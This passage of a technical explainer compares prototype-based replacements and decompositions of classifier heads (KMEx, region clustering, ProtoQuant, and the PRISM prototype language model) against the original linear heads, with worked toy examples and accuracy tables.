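where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together, and Σ⁺ is its pseudoinverse. Multiplying by Σ⁺ shrinks the directions in which the features vary most. In the example, the centred average for "sled dog" is (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5). Suppose that within each class the features vary independently, fur with a variance of 10 and the other two with a variance of 1. The formula then gives weights proportional to (−0.1, 1, −1), which nearly ignore fur. If the variation within classes disappears and the averages are evenly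 spaced, the weights line up with the centred averages.

The networks also had much less training. Boubekki and Clemmensen trained them for only 10 or 30 passes through the data, depending on the dataset, following the procedure in *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training* (Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues, 2023). Short training can't be the whole explanation, though. The STL10 network has the highest estimated alignment of the three, even though it reached a training accuracy of only 95.6% and the other two reached 100%.

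Collapse also has preconditions, which *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) lists as balanced classes, consistent labels, training well beyond zero error, and at most one more class than the features have dimensions. ImageNet's 1,000 classes break the last condition for a ResNet34, whose features have 512 dimensions. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that features collapse on training images in many settings but not on test images, which an explanation usually has to cover.

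*Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) nevertheless uses the head's weights as a practical substitute for the geometry of the class averages. Given the estimates above, it seems better to measure how closely the weights and averages align in each network before relying on this substitution.

### Classifying by the nearest centre

Gautam and colleagues call their replacement for the linear head KMEx, short for K-Means Explainer. It works in four steps.

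1. Freeze the backbone and compute the feature vector of every training image.
2. Run k-means clustering on each class separately. K-means assigns each feature vector to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the centres settle.
3. Discard the linear head. For a new picture, find the nearest centre among all classes and predict that centre's class.
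4. Illustrate each centre with the training image closest to it.

With several centres, a class can have several prototypes, for example for different poses of a bird. Simply giving a linear head more weight vectors per class does not achieve this. In preliminary experiments by Boubekki and Clemmensen, a single direction came to dominate each class.

The next table gives the test accuracies that Boubekki and Clemmensen report, averaged over five runs.

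| Classifier | MNIST | STL10 | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original linear head | 99.4% | 86.1% | 79.1% |
| KMEx, five centres per class | 99.4% | 85.6% | 78.6% |
| Centres of local features, last block | 99.4% | 85.5% | 75.2% |
| Centres of local features, last three blocks | 98.5% | 77.9% | 52.8% |
| ProtoPNet | 99.4% | 72.7% | 66.4% |

KMEx loses at most half a percentage point of accuracy. In the original experiments on seven datasets, Gautam and colleagues found a difference of at most 0.3 points. Every KMEx prediction depends on the prototypes, so these results are a test of them, unlike the full accuracy that Tan and colleagues obtained by restoring the residual. Accuracy drops when the centres are badly placed. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 85.3% to 51.1% when Gautam and colleagues used a variant of k-means that repeatedly splits the data in two.

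Every KMEx centre was also the nearest centre to some training images. In ProtoPNet, 16% to 70% of the prototypes, depending on the dataset, were not the closest match for any. A user who inspected those prototypes would learn little about how the network classifies images.

### Centres for regions of a picture

A centre computed from whole-image features has no heatmap showing which parts of an image it represents, so Boubekki and Clemmensen cluster local feature vectors to explain regions. Each grid position votes for the class of its nearest centre, and the image is assigned the class with the most votes. With features from the last block of layers, accuracy on CUB is 75.2%, about four points below the original head. An earlier version by Gautam and colleagues reached 70.0%, compared with 78.6% for their original network. The newer version scales all local vectors to the same length before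 clustering, which may explain part of the improvement.

The grid in the last block is coarse, so Boubekki and Clemmensen also combine the outputs of the last three blocks. They enlarge these outputs to a common resolution, scale them, and join them into one longer vector per position. The resulting regions follow the image outlines more closely, but accuracy on CUB drops to 52.8%, which Boubekki and Clemmensen attribute to a less distinct class signal in the earlier layers.

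Unlike the votes, their display describes the original classifier, because it still uses the original weights. The clusters determine the regions, and each region's colour shows its average score under the original class weight vector. Averaging within regions doesn't change the average over the whole grid, so at the resolution of the last block the coloured regions still account for the original logit, up to a scaling factor.

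### Equal accuracy and equal reasons

Gautam and colleagues state that KMEx produces a new model, whose predictions come from prototypes that the original did not contain. The sled dog example shows how the two models can differ. A nearest-centre classifier with centres (4, 1, 0) and (5, 0, 1) classifies both typical animals correctly, as the original head does. A sled dog with unusually thick fur has the features (6, 1, 0).

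| Classifier | "Sled dog" | "Wolf" | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original head, logit (higher wins) | 1 | −1 | Sled dog |
| Nearest centre, squared distance (lower wins) | 4 | 3 | Wolf |

The original head gives no weight to fur. The new classifier counts thick fur as evidence for a wolf, because the average wolf has more of it. If dogs with thick fur are rare, the two classifiers have almost the same accuracy, but an explanation based on the centres would wrongly say that the original head uses fur.

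Agreement between the original head and its replacement would measure how often this happens, but neither Gautam and colleagues nor Boubekki and Clemmensen report it. On CUB, where the accuracies are 79.1% and 78.6%, the two classifiers could agree on anywhere from 57.7% to 99.5% of the test pictures. On MNIST they must agree on at least 98.8%. The true figures are probably towards the upper end, since both classifiers use the same features. Measuring them would take a single pass through the test set.

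The closest available measurement comes from the neural collapse study, in which Papyan and colleagues plotted the share of test images on which the original head and the nearest class average disagree. That share approached zero during training. This supports replacing the head with centres in networks trained as long as theirs, which made at least ten times as many passes through the data as those in the original KMEx experiments.

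Gautam and colleagues instead measured how far each model's heatmaps diverged from the original model's on 100 images per dataset. They made the heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a prediction's score backwards through the network to the pixels. KMEx's divergence ranged from 0.09 to 0.72 and ProtoPNet's from 0.75 to 4.79, where 0 means identical heatmaps. Gautam and colleagues point out that this is expected because KMEx shares its entire backbone with the original. The result mostly reflects the shared layers, so it would be useful to compare KMEx with a different head on the same backbone, perhaps even an inaccurate one.

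Centres can also make it look as if the original head uses features that it ignores. Some of the regional centres on CUB captured background, and Gautam and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned to exploit background cues. But k-means, like NMF, finds whatever is common in the features, whether or not the original head uses it. One can check a background centre by taking its dot product with each class weight vector. If the dot products are about the same for every class, that background does not affect the original head's choice.

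### A codebook and a new head

*ProtoQuant* also freezes the backbone, but its prototypes belong to no particular class. It trains in two stages.

1. Learn a codebook, a list of typical local feature vectors, usually ten times as long as the list of classes. Training assigns each local vector to the code with the highest cosine and moves the code towards it, without using class labels.
2. Train a new head on the codes. At each grid position, the head converts the cosines with all codes into probabilities. It keeps the highest probability that each code reaches anywhere in the picture and multiplies it by learned class weights, which cannot be negative.

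There is no residual term, so the new head cannot use anything the codes miss. The cost in accuracy is small when it can use the whole codebook:

| Network and data | Original head | ProtoQuant |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 80.85% | 77.86% |
| ConvNeXt-Large, ImageNet | 84.14% | 82.87% |
| ViT-B/16 with averaged patches, ImageNet | 80.70% | 80.13% |
| ResNet-50, CUB | 84.5% | 82.5% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, CUB | 88.4% | 87.6% |

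A person could not read a full explanation of this kind, because the evidence for a class is spread over many codes. Keeping only the ten codes with the largest weights for each class lowered accuracy on CUB from 87.76% to 67.21%. Further training, which apparently adjusted the codes as well as the head, raised it to 86.07%. The adjusted codes may no longer be as close to the data, which would be worth checking.

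A code that is close to the data also isn't necessarily a recognisable part. The paper reports a purity of 0.47 on birds, compared with 0.46 for ProtoPNet. A purity of 1 would mean that each prototype always marks the same annotated body part. The codes do better on stability. When an optimiser altered pixels outside the marked region, accuracy fell by 1.73 percentage points with ConvNeXt-Tiny, compared with 8.2 for ProtoPNet.

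To check its codebook, *ProtoQuant* replaces each local vector with its code and runs the original head on the result. On CUB, with a codebook of 500 codes, the original head was only 1.44 points less accurate than the new one. With the vectors replaced, a logit is the average of w·c over the codes c in the picture, so every code has a fixed score for each class under the original weights. These scores explain the original head, with the difference between each local vector and its code as the residual.

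### Prototypes trained into a language model

A language model also ends in a linear head. Its classes are the tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next, and each token has its own weight vector. The evidence for replacing these vectors with averages is weaker than in image classifiers. Wu and Papyan trained small language models with 29,233 tokens and at most 1,024 dimensions, and the weight vectors did not align with the centred averages. The head and the nearest average still agreed far more often than chance, and more often in larger models, but models with so many more tokens than dimensions cannot reach full collapse in the usual way.

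Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, keep the weights and rewrite the features instead. Their model, PRISM, has a list of prototypes p₁ to p_K that it learns together with the rest of the network. At each position in a text, it computes the cosine between the feature vector z and every prototype, sets negative values to zero, and keeps the k largest as amounts a. With W as the table of all token weight vectors, the logits are

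Wz = a₁(Wp₁) + … + a_k(Wp_k) + Wr

where the sum runs over the k active prototypes and r is what they leave of z. Each prototype raises or lowers the same tokens in the same proportions wherever it is active. In a story about repairing something broken "with a little" of an unnamed remedy, one prototype favoured "bit", as in the common phrase, another favoured "help" and "work", and a third "love" and "care".

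The equation would hold for any prototypes, so the training loss has to tie them to the data. Besides the usual penalty for wrong predictions, the loss penalises the length of r, pulls each prototype towards the nearest real feature vector, and pulls each feature vector towards its nearest prototype. Ley and colleagues tested these choices on a model with 124 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. They measured closeness as the average cosine similarity between each prototype and its best match in real text.

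| Setting | Loss | Closeness to the data | Added loss without the residual | Added loss without the prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 active prototypes, no pull towards the data | 1.244 | 0.179 | 0.610 | 7.921 |
| 16 active prototypes | 1.251 | 0.987 | 0.636 | 8.076 |
| 8 active prototypes | 1.253 | 0.989 | 0.951 | 7.565 |
| 64 active prototypes | 1.246 | 0.987 | 0.196 | 8.935 |

Keeping the prototypes close to the data raises this model's loss by less than 0.01. Vectors far from any real text predict about as well, so a low loss is no evidence that prototypes are meaningful. The prototypes account for most of the prediction, but with 16 active prototypes, removing the residual still cuts the probability of the correct token by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 64, the factor is only 1.2, but an explanation with 64 terms is much harder to read.

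How much accuracy PRISM loses in larger models depends on the training data. Across seven multiple-choice tests, it averaged 1.3 to 2.1 percentage points less than ordinary models with 124 to 760 million parameters. At 1.6 billion parameters, a later PRISM run with more prototypes and fewer active at once matched the ordinary model when trained on one text collection (48.95% against 48.89%). On another collection, PRISM was 2.35 points behind and caught up only after training on five times as much text.

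Ley and colleagues also tested whether prototypes control what their labels suggest. They used a keyword list to select 86 prototypes, out of 16,384, that favoured sexual words, and subtracted five times their contribution during text generation. An automated judge's average score for sexual content fell from 0.668 to 0.154 on a scale from 0 to 2. Some of this drop follows directly from the procedure, which lowers the logits of the words used to choose the prototypes. The judged quality of the text is more informative. It stayed at about 1.0 out of 2, so the selected prototypes apparently did little else that mattered.

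The most relevant experiment for explaining an existing model added prototypes to a network that was already trained. It started with an ordinary language model trained on the same stories and fitted prototypes to it in five ways.

| Model | Loss | Support for the correct token carried by prototypes | Closeness to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes fitted to a finished model | 1.227–1.249 | 60–72% | 0.27–0.47 |
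| PRISM trained from scratch | 1.251 | 94% | 0.987 |

Prototypes fitted afterwards leave more to the residual and are much further from real examples, though the predictions are as good. All five fits also retrained the output weights, so although they partly succeeded, they did not decompose the original head.
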